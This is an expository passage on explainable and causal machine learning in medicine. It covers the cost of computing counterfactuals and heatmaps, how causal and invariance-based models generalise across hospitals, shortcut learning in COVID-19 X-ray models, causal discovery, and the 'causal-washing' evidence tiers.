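The closest counterfactual for a linear classifier is easy to find, but Artelt and colleagues report that the problem can become NP-hard if a neural network must also classify the changed record as plausible. In medicine, a search that ignores plausibility may return a combination of test results that no patient could have.

The choice of distance measure can also affect how hard a counterfactual is to compute. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, compares a patient with the most similar recorded cases. If its features are continuous, the closest counterfactual is hard to find when distance is the sum of the absolute changes, as in the formula of Wachter and colleagues, but easy when it is the straight-line distance. If its features are yes-or-no, the closest counterfactual is hard to find with either measure.

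Artelt and colleagues also prove that the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which penalises both a missed prediction and changes to the record, can be hard to optimise even approximately. For neural networks, additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no features, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless P = NP.

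This does not imply that practical methods return extremely distant counterfactuals, since a record with 30 yes-or-no entries allows at most 30 changes. An exponential gap has to come mainly from missing the requested prediction. The paper also cites an earlier result about distance itself. For a neural network with n neurons, a fast algorithm's counterfactual can be roughly ln n times as far away as the closest one, or about seven times for 1,000 neurons.

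These are worst cases, and the explanation for a particular patient may be easy to compute. Developers normally follow gradients or use evolutionary search, which tries random changes and keeps the best. These methods often find a useful counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the closest. Anyone can check that the proposed change flips the prediction by running the model once, but proving that no smaller change would do so can require an enormous search. A regulator could therefore reasonably require a valid counterfactual, but for many neural networks nobody could verify a claim that it was the closest.

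These results all concern searches that ignore how the features affect each other. Artelt and colleagues found no complexity results for counterfactuals that use a causal model, and call the gap "alarming". The causal problem is in general at least as hard as the ordinary one, because it includes the ordinary problem as the case where no feature affects another. However, computing the effects of a given change in a known structural causal model takes only one pass through the equations.

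### Measured times for heatmaps

Xiong and colleagues timed 12 explanation methods for vision-language models on chest X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels. They used Nvidia A100 data-centre processors. The table gives the average time for nine of the methods.

| Method | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.40 |
| Raw attention | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.60 |
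| Asking the model for the location | 1.09 |
| MedFocus | 1.65 |
| Random masking (RISE) | 2.49 |
| Occlusion | 2.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.60 |

Occlusion takes about two seconds longer than Grad-CAM, so getting direct evidence about the model takes little extra time on a single X-ray. Integrated gradients is the slowest method because it computes gradients at 36 points between the baseline and the image.

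RISE runs the model on 64 randomly masked images, taking about 0.04 seconds per run. At that rate, MedFocus's 15 runs would take 0.6 seconds, so MedFocus probably spends most of its time finding the anatomical regions. Testing all 2,048 combinations of regions would take about 80 seconds.

MedFocus also saves time on answers with written reasoning. For each hidden region, it rescores the original text in one pass through the model, while generating a new 100-token answer would take about 100 passes. Rescoring can show that the region affected the original answer, but not what the model would have written with the region hidden.

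### Measured times for counterfactual images

Explanations that require generating images take longer to compute. In *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) compared their new method, TIME, with two earlier ones, ACE and DiME, on photographs of faces. On a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016, TIME took 45 seconds per image, ACE took 62 and DiME took 163. DiME took only 3.6 times as long as TIME despite needing about ten times as many arithmetic operations, so the number of operations does not reliably predict the running time.

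Zeng and colleagues tested MedDiME on medical images of 512 × 512 pixels, using one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They report its speed and memory use relative to three earlier methods.

| Compared with | MedDiME's speed | MedDiME's peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | More than 40 times faster | 10 times lower |
| FastDiME | 4 times faster | 13 times lower |
| MaskDiME | 2.5 times faster | 7 times lower |

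The largest gain in speed and the largest gain in memory are over different methods. The speed gain over MaskDiME, the fastest of the three older methods, is useful but modest.

Geiger and colleagues generated healthy versions of scans as baselines for integrated gradients, using an L40S, a newer data-centre processor. Generating one baseline took an autoencoder between 0.06 and 2.44 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and a diffusion model between 0.09 and 0.74 seconds. The diffusion model looks faster partly because its images were 128 × 128 pixels, while the autoencoder's were 512 × 512, or 16 times as many pixels. The times do not include computing the heatmap.

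Only comparisons within one study, on the same hardware and images, show which method is faster. Dividing DiME's 163 seconds by 40 does not give a meaningful time for MedDiME, because the two measurements used different processors, image sizes and settings. The baselines of Geiger and colleagues are not comparable with either, since the diffusion model was not used to find a change that flips a particular classifier's prediction. Xiong and colleagues explained models with billions of parameters, and much of their measured time depends on model size.

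### The cost of preparation

Geiger and colleagues trained their autoencoders in 28 to 65 minutes and their diffusion models in 11 to 41 hours. Even 41 hours is modest if a hospital uses the model often. At 100 scans a day, it comes to four seconds of training per scan over the first year.

Zeng and colleagues took 40 to 80 hours to train a diffusion model on pixels at higher resolution. MedDiME trains on compressed images instead, and its diffusion model reached its best quality 4 to 10 times faster. It also needs its own classifier for compressed images, which trained 3 to 7 times faster than one for ordinary images.

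A developer who updates the classifier has to repeat some of this work. A diffusion model that learned only what scans look like can stay in use. The developer has to recompute the stored ReX explanations that Kelly and colleagues' method uses, because those explanations describe the old classifier.

A causal graph has a different kind of cost. The number of possible graphs without loops on n variables follows the formula

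a_n = Σ_{k=1}^{n} (−1)^{k+1} C(n, k) 2^{k(n−k)} a_{n−k}, with a_0 = 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. Three variables allow 25 graphs, four allow 543, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would need more than 130 years for ten variables.

Medical knowledge greatly reduces this number. If doctors can put the ten variables in causal order, for example age before smoking and smoking before lung function, only 45 arrows are possible. That leaves 2^45, or about 3.5 × 10^13, graphs, which the same computer could check in ten hours. Algorithms for learning graphs avoid listing every possibility, but they still need data and assumptions that can distinguish the graphs. For a graph of this size, paying experts to decide which arrows to draw may well cost more than the computing.

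### What each saving gives up

The usual way to avoid a billion subsets is to sample. In the invented example of the 80-year-old with high lactate, lactate's contribution averages 15 points over all orders, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If the software averages over M randomly chosen orders, the standard error is

4.4 / √M

With 100 feature orders, the sampling error is 0.44 points, and using 400 orders halves it. For a model with 30 features, 100 orders take about 3,000 model runs if each order uses one randomly chosen reference patient. Choosing the patient at random adds some more noise.

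Sampling estimates the scores rather than computing them exactly, so two features with nearly equal values may swap places in the ranking. The same patient can also get a slightly different explanation each time, unless the software reuses the same random choices. Sampling doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because they concern exact values. In a large committee, sampling would easily miss a member whose vote matters in only one group out of a billion, but a doctor has little use for such a small effect.

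KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples subsets of features and fits a weighted regression to the predictions. Marzouk and colleagues note that its explanations have no formal guarantees. Sampling more subsets does not correct a poor choice of reference patients or, for conditional values, a poor model of how the features depend on each other.

An amortised explainer does most of the computation in advance by training a second network to produce explanations directly. Each new patient then needs only one run of that network. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for Shapley values. FADO, the network that estimates the effect of every column in a table, uses the same principle. The error in these explanations depends on how well the second network has learned its task, and it may be largest for unusual patients, whose predictions a doctor might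 most want to check. A developer can estimate the error by recomputing a few explanations with a slower method.

Compressing the image reduces the computation needed to generate a new one but makes the edits coarser. In MedDiME, each position in the compressed grid stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels. The method also widens the area it may edit, so selecting a single position opens a square about 40 pixels wide to editing. This is adequate for a mole that fills much of a photograph but crude for a tiny nodule. MaskDiME, which edits pixels directly, changed the images less when turning melanomas into harmless moles or the reverse, with an average pixel difference of 0.039, compared with 0.050 for MedDiME.

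TIME reuses Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, and learns only a few new text codes. Training takes hours, while earlier methods needed days. TIME also needs only the classifier's predictions, so auditors could use it on commercial software whose inner workings are secret. But it did worse than DiME when the task was to change a person's apparent age. TIME flipped 89.9% of predictions, compared with 97.0% for DiME, and face recognition software matched 79.3% of its images to the original person, compared with 95.0% for DiME. Jeanneret and colleagues did not test medical images, which a general generator may reproduce less well.

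Kelly and colleagues' method computes its ReX explanations in advance. The number of model runs for a new scan is then at most the number of rectangle sizes multiplied by the number of stored brightness values. Ten sizes and 200 values would mean no more than 2,000 runs. But the search can use only values from the stored explanations, so if the reference images contain few examples of a type of tumour, the method may miss changes that would flip the prediction.

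### Where cost is still a barrier

None of these studies timed explanations in a working hospital, so any judgement from their figures is rough. For an emergency chest X-ray, speed is no longer a good reason to choose an attention map over a test that hides parts of the image, since both finish within three seconds on suitable hardware. A method that takes 45 seconds or more per image, as the face generators did, may be too slow if the doctor has to act immediately.

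Three-dimensional scans take longer to explain. Testing 256 patches on each of 300 slices of a head CT takes 76,800 runs, or about 51 minutes at 0.04 seconds each. Testing only the five slices around a suspected bleed cuts the time to 51 seconds, but the software can miss evidence elsewhere in the scan. A smaller model or several processors would shorten both times. Routine scans often wait in a queue before a radiologist opens them, so the software can prepare their explanations during the wait.

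Explaining risk scores on a ward rarely takes too much computation. If the model is linear or adds up decision trees, exact marginal SHAP values are easy to compute. For a neural network, estimating them by sampling, with 3,000 model runs for each of 500 patients, takes 25 minutes at 1,000 predictions a second, which is fast enough for an hourly update. Exact conditional values with dozens of correlated features remain impractical to compute for most models, so hospitals have to approximate them or use marginal values.

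An offline audit can use much slower methods. At 163 seconds per image, 10,000 counterfactual images would take 19 days on one old graphics card, and several cards could share the work. Memory is a stricter limit, because a program that does not fit in the processor's memory cannot run without changes. If a method needed 65 GB, a thirteenfold reduction would bring it to 5 GB, which an ordinary workstation can provide. For a hospital that cannot send patient scans to an outside data centre, that reduction may matter more than the gain in speed.

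## Whether causal models hold up in new hospitals and new tasks

Medical models often perform worse in hospitals that did not supply their training data. Mesinovic and colleagues mention a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that did well in the laboratory but rejected patients' photographs as ungradable in community clinics, where the lighting differed. Hospitals had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the pandemic because patients no longer resembled those in its training data.

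Causal modelling is one possible way to handle these distribution shifts. A new scanner changes how a diseased lung looks on a scan, and a new admissions policy changes which patients arrive, but neither changes how the disease develops. Das and Tan treat each shift as an intervention on one part of the causal graph that leaves the rest unchanged. A model that relies only on the unchanged relationships should therefore work in the new hospital without retraining.

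### Invariance and transportability

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate the idea with a small causal graph for skin cancer that contains two causes of the disease and two symptoms. A hospital wants to use a model from another hospital whose patients have different skin tones, and skin tone affects one of the symptoms. The researchers record this difference by adding a shift node to the graph, with an arrow to every variable that arises differently in the two hospitals.

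A set of features I is invariant if the outcome has the same probability given those features in both hospitals:

P_source(y | x_I) = P_target(y | x_I)

The two causes form an invariant set if the disease arises in the same way in both places. Adding the symptom that skin tone does not affect gives a larger invariant set, which can predict the disease better, but adding the other symptom destroys the invariance. Suppose this other symptom is a dark mole, and 10% of the moles examined at each hospital are cancers. At the first hospital, 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless moles look dark, so a dark mole has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31% probability of being cancer. At the second, 90% of cancers and 60% of harmless moles look dark, so the probability is 14%.

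Transportability is a broader property. A quantity is transportable if the graph shows how to calculate it for the target hospital from the source's data, sometimes with a few facts about the target. For a treatment effect that depends on a patient characteristic z, the formula is

P_target(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_source(y | do(x), z) P_target(z)

The hypothetical drug in the section on treatment effects lowered mortality by 10 percentage points in severe illness and 5 in mild illness, or 7.5 on average. In a second hospital where only 20% of patients are severely ill, the average reduction would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points. This holds only if patients with the same severity benefit equally in both hospitals.

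### Predicting a disease from its effects

Imaging models infer a cause from its effect, since they detect a disease from the changes it makes to the scan. A model limited to the causes of a disease could not use the image at all. In imaging, "causal features" therefore usually means the parts of the image that the disease altered, rather than scanner marks and other shortcuts.

Even if a disease looks the same on scans everywhere, the probability that a patient with a given scan has it depends on how common the disease is among the patients scanned. Suppose a sign appears on the scans of 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, someone with the sign has a 67% chance of having it. In a screening programme where 2% have it, the chance is 14%. A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct the probabilities,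 but checking only the AUC will not reveal the problem, because the model still ranks patients equally well.

A new scanner is harder to handle because it can change both the 80% and the 10%. The developer then needs images from the new scanner or a model of how it changes the images.

### The COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that accurately detected covid-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; final version 2021) trained similar networks to find out what they learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Researchers had usually taken positive training images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease.

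Their first dataset used this design, with 408 positive X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the region around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from more similar sources.

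Simpler models generalised no better. DeGrave and colleagues also tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19. The gap remained, so a difference in what the labels meant does not explain it.

Heatmaps often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on X-rays to mark left and right. Heatmaps alone are weak evidence of a shortcut, but DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of covid-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

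Testing on outside data can miss shortcuts that also work in that data. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view in both datasets. If covid-19 is more common among men in two hospitals, a network that detects sex will do better than chance in both without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of covid-19. They could not measure this directly because they could not remove every shortcut.

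Better data collection can remove some shortcuts without a causal model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one type of shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

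### Sixteen comparisons with ordinary models

The covid-19 study shows how badly a model can fail when it relies on non-causal features, but it did not test whether using only causal features works better. Nastl and Hardt (2024) made that comparison in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks, about half of them medical. Each task used tabular data divided into groups called domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. The researchers trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

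Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included others such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change because of it. They labelled high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease "anti-causal", meaning effects of the disease.

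| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In one study, researchers trained about 42,000 models across 16 tasks. In every task, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains than that of models with only causal features. The models with only causal features had the smaller drop in just one task, predicting death in hospital, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

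Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome. In all five, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. On their own, anti-causal features did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they performed very poorly in the new domain.

Eight tasks had enough data to test methods designed to find invariant relationships. One of these methods, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the data for which the same predictor is best in every training domain. None of the methods improved on a standard model that used the arguably causal features.

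The small size of the causal sets explains part of the result. Five features out of 7,491 cannot describe how ill an intensive care patient is, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they contain much more information. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with these sets was indistinguishable from the drop with all features, so choosing features for their causal role still did not make accuracy more stable.

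Nastl and Hardt may also have misclassified some features, but this is unlikely to explain their result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider sets, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The result held in every task except predicting whether pupils would answer school questions correctly.

These findings are consistent with causal theory. Under the relevant theorem, a predictor based on the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error if shifts can change the features by any amount, the data include every cause, and the outcome arises in the same way everywhere. But a hospital needs good predictions for its own patients, who may differ only mildly from the training patients. If two hospitals differ only in how many patients of each kind they treat, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other, whether or not its features are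 causes.

Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may do better at predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital. The asthma case shows why, because patients with asthma would no longer receive intensive care, a very large shift from hospital conditions.

### How large the shift has to be

Researchers at CHAI, the British research hub, replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) by re-examining three of the datasets, on income, public health insurance and voting. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains. Many non-causal features had stable relationships. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the supposed causes were either mislabelled or confounded by unrecorded variables,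 so the conditions for invariance did not hold.

They also simulated data in which causal features do better. A simplified version has one causal feature x and one non-causal feature r, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1:

y = x + s × r + noise

In the training data s is 1, so a model with both features learns to predict x + r, and a model with only the causal feature predicts x. If the noise has variance 1, the average squared error in a new hospital is (1 − s)² + 1 for the model with both features and s² + 1 for the causal model.

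| s in the new hospital | Error with both features | Error with the causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The causal model does better only after the non-causal relationship has lost more than half its strength. In Nastl and Hardt's datasets, most such relationships seem to have changed much less than that.

This defense of the theory leaves a practical difficulty. If experts can't reliably identify causes that have a stable relationship to the outcome, a list of causes is a poor guide to which relationships will hold in new settings. A developer with records from several hospitals can check directly whether each relationship is stable, without a causal graph.

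Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used this kind of information in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, which combined nine databases covering 400,000 intensive care patients on three continents. The models predicted circulatory failure 8 hours ahead, kidney injury 48 hours ahead, and future blood levels of lactate and creatinine.

Anchor regression minimises the usual squared errors plus a penalty for average errors that differ between databases:

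Σ_e [Σ_{i in e} r_i² + (γ − 1) n_e r̄_e²]

Here r_i is the error for patient i, r̄_e is the average error in database e, and n_e is its number of patients. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. A larger γ increases the penalty for predicting too high on average in one hospital and too low in another.

Vasopressors raise blood pressure in every hospital. They are also associated with death because doctors give them to very ill patients, but the strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. A model that relies on the association will tend to overestimate risk where doctors prescribe the drugs freely. The penalty might help because it discourages this reliance.

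The anchor regression penalty improved predictions in databases that the models had not trained on, especially those least like the training data, such as one from a Chinese children's hospital. Anchor regression can keep every feature, so it avoids the loss of information that weakened Nastl and Hardt's causal models. But it isn't meant to identify causes, and Londschien and colleagues describe it as "causality-inspired".

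*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), another intensive care study, suggests a similar conclusion. It presents cDEEP, a model that uses only variables identified as direct causes of the outcome. A version with all the variables generalised even better than cDEEP.

Londschien and colleagues found that the best strategy also depends on how many local patients a hospital can learn from. With very little local data, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to its own patients. With plenty, it should train only on its own data, because outside data no longer help.

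Kostin and colleagues worked out when causal knowledge helps a hospital make better use of a small local sample. In the skin cancer example, the hospital may not know whether the second symptom has shifted, so it must choose between two candidate models. The number of local patients it needs to choose reliably is inversely proportional to the difference between the models' errors on local patients. With fewer patients, no algorithm can reliably match the better model. In linear causal models, large shifts between hospitals produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge helps most when hospitals differ most. The proofs cover only linear regression, but the intensive care results fit this pattern.

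### Training on counterfactual images

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a shortcut by adding counterfactual images to its training data. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas tested this in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (September 2026), using chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large American collection. They selected training images so that pleural effusion was strongly associated with the patient's sex. They then generated one artificial image for each real one, so that the artificial images had the opposite association and cancelled out the original one.

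In the causal graph, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. Three types of generator added or removed an effusion in different ways. The simplest changed the effusion and kept everything else fixed. Another also changed every characteristic associated with the effusion, including age. The causal generator changed lung volume but not age, because the fluid compresses the lung but has no effect on age.

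The researchers then tested effusion classifiers on MIMIC, a dataset from a different hospital. The age gap is the difference in AUC between the age groups with the best and worst results.

| Images added to the training data | AUC on MIMIC | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.087 |
| Counterfactuals, other characteristics fixed | 0.891 | 0.062 |
| Counterfactuals, all associated characteristics changed | 0.894 | 0.077 |
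| Counterfactuals, causal | 0.897 | 0.067 |

About three quarters of the improvement in AUC came from adding counterfactual images, whichever generator made them. AUC was only 0.0025 higher with the causal generator than with the one that follows associations, which is weak evidence of a benefit from the causal graph, given three training runs per method. The benefit was clearer for age. The generator that follows associations made patients younger when it removed an effusion and older when it added one, which strengthened the link between age and disease in the training data.

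The advantage of a causal model depends on having the right graph. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the graph's arrows in a test on artificial images of digits, the causal generator did only as well as the worse of the other two generators in each comparison.

Counterfactual images also cannot fix training data in which a shortcut perfectly predicts the label. When every man in the training set was healthy and every woman had an effusion, the AUC on CheXpert was 0.50 without added images and 0.53 with causal counterfactuals. The early covid-19 datasets had the same problem, since the source of an image revealed its label. A generator trained on such data cannot learn to distinguish the disease from the source.

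### Making scans look as if they came from one site

Harmonisation removes differences between scanners or hospitals before a model uses the data. *Harmonization with Flow-based Causal Inference* (Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos, 2021) treats this as a counterfactual question about what the measurements would have been if every scan had come from the same site. The study used 6,921 brain MRI scans, reduced to the volumes of 145 brain regions. In its causal graph, age, sex and site all affect these volumes. The study changes the site variable using the same method that deep structural causal models use for whole images.

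The table shows the average error, in years, of a model trained to estimate people's ages from scans in one study and then tested on scans from other studies.

| Test study | Without harmonisation | With causal harmonisation | Model trained on the test study |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSA, weaker scanner | 7.21 | 6.92 | 6.77 |
| UK Biobank | 7.27 | 6.44 | 6.14 |
| SHIP | 17.14 | 15.68 | 11.36 |

Harmonisation removed most of the extra error in the first two studies but only a quarter of it in SHIP, a German population study. ComBat, an established method that adjusts each site's averages and spread, already reduced the error in UK Biobank to 6.62 years. The p-values for the causal method's advantage over the alternatives ranged from 0.06 to 0.41, so the advantage could be due to chance.

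Accuracy in classifying Alzheimer's disease at a new site rose slightly, from 71.9% to 73.7% in one direction of transfer and from 70.4% to 73.3% in the other. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.00001, which are hard to reconcile with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points across only five test rounds.

"Site" is also an ambiguous cause, because studies differ in the people they recruit as well as in their scanners. Changing the site in the model may therefore remove real health differences along with the scanner's influence.

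### An explanation that holds in one collection

A model can keep its accuracy in a new hospital while the explanation of its answers stops being true. Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests of CheXagent show signs of this problem. Hiding the area inside the radiologist's box had a clear extra effect on VinDr-CXR (0.568) but not on PadChest (0.038, 95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.100).

The upper end of the PadChest interval is less than a fifth of the effect on VinDr-CXR. Blurring the box instead of covering it with a grey patch gave a larger difference on VinDr-CXR, 0.692, so the patch's colour does not explain the result there.

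Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that CheXagent relies on the marked area when the annotation style matches what it learned in training. The collections may also differ in their mix of findings, box sizes and question difficulty, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from that of annotation style. A hospital that wants to know whether CheXagent relies on the diseased area in its own X-rays would have to repeat the test on them.

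### What each new task requires

Moving a causal method to a different disease or type of scan takes more work than moving it to a new hospital. The graph that links age, effusion and lung volume does not apply to melanoma. Someone has to decide which variables matter, which arrows connect them and what may be missing, then find data on those variables.

The usefulness of a causal graph also depends on its level of detail. Mesinovic and colleagues point out that a relationship between two brain regions may consist of opposing effects in their subregions. A graph that is useful for whole regions can therefore mislead someone who studies smaller ones.

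Xiong and colleagues' benchmark for testing explanations of image models requires expert annotations and an image editor that can remove a finding. In May 2026, they reported that chest X-rays were the only type of medical image for which both were publicly available.

The procedure itself could work for other scans. For bleeding in the brain, a developer would need CT scans with outlined bleeds and an editor that could replace a bleed with healthy tissue. Ibrahim and colleagues add that nobody has yet developed causal generators that are good enough for three-dimensional images. This matters for CT and MRI, where a convincing edit has to be consistent across neighbouring slices.

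Much of the evidence about causal explanations of medical images comes from chest X-rays, so it may not apply to tasks where the disease is smaller, more diffuse or visible only over time.

### Learning a causal graph from records

Causal discovery tries to reduce this work by inferring the graph from data. Many algorithms begin by linking every pair of variables, then remove a link if the two variables are independent after accounting for other variables. In the kidney simulation, smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Smoking and kidney disease are associated in the general population, but not among people with the same blood pressure status, so the algorithm removes the direct link between them.

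The direction of the remaining links may be unclear. A chain from smoking through hypertension to kidney disease implies the same pattern of independence as a chain in the opposite direction. Researchers need medical knowledge, experiments or further assumptions to choose between them.

Standard algorithms also assume causal sufficiency, which means that no unrecorded variable causes two of the recorded ones. They further assume that the patients in the data are not a selected group, and that two variables are never independent just because opposite effects cancel out. Hospital records often violate the first two assumptions. For example, diabetes leads to both insulin use and kidney disease. If the records omit diabetes, the other two remain associated among patients who are alike in every other recorded way, so the algorithm keeps a link between them. Using only hospital patients can create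 further false links.

Methods for discovering causes have performed poorly on real data so far. Nastl and Hardt tried the PC algorithm, which assumes that no common causes are unrecorded; FCI, which allows for unrecorded causes; and invariant causal prediction, which looks for features with a stable relationship to the outcome across domains. PC found causes in 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14, and invariant causal prediction in 1 of 6. PC selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect. None of the selected sets predicted better than the features Nastl and Hardt had chosen as arguably causal.

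Experimental data should make causal discovery easier, but they don't guarantee success. Mesinovic and colleagues describe CausalBench, a benchmark that uses measurements from single cells after researchers disturbed particular genes. At first, established methods that used the experimental data did no better than methods that used only observational data. Later methods did much better, partly because their developers dropped common assumptions, including causal sufficiency (that there are no unmeasured common causes) and the absence of causal loops.

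Privacy is a separate obstacle, because a single hospital may have too few patients and may not be allowed to share their records. ICT&health's *Causal AI enables research without sharing raw data* (2026) describes a solution proposed by Constructor University in Germany and the University of Genoa. Each hospital analyses its own records and sends only a summary of possible causal relationships, and the evidence for them, to a central system that combines the summaries.

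Federated causal discovery can make more data usable, but it does not remove hidden confounding. If every hospital fails to record diabetes, they may all report the same false link between insulin and kidney disease, and their agreement will make it look more credible. Disagreement between hospitals is also hard to interpret, because a relationship may really differ between two groups of patients.

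### "Causal-washing" and tiers of evidence

Mesinovic and colleagues warn against "causal-washing," which includes never estimating the effect of an intervention, supporting a causal claim only with accurate predictions, and not stating the assumptions behind the claim. They propose three tiers to match the claim to the evidence.

| Tier | What the researchers claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
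| 1. Causally inspired | A causal idea shaped the design, but the model does not identify causes | No evidence of causation |
| 2. Causally structured | The model learns a causal structure or estimates effects | Plausible assumptions and agreement with existing knowledge |
| 3. Causally validated | The model has revealed an unknown causal relationship | A plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent groups, an experiment or prospective intervention study, and a sensitivity analysis |

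A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to account for the result. Anchor regression fits the first tier because it uses the idea of invariance but involves no causal claim. Its better performance in unfamiliar hospitals is useful even without one.

A model can meet the second tier by recovering known cancer pathways and still be wrong about a pathway that nobody has studied. Doctors can rely on the known pathways without the model, but they need separate evidence for a new one.

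Mesinovic and colleagues also sketch a score for combining different kinds of evidence. In their example, a model proposes that amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain, causes cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease. They suppose that the mechanism is plausible and the association replicates, but that genetic studies and drug trials find no meaningful effect on cognition. The weighted score is

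0.20 + 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.15 + 0 = 0

where the final zero stands for an inconclusive sensitivity analysis. They interpret the result as a reason for caution. But the weights are questionable, because replication of the association counts for 0.25 and the drug trials for only 0.15. Repeating an observational study in more hospitals can reproduce the same confounding, while a randomised trial tests directly whether removing amyloid helps patients.
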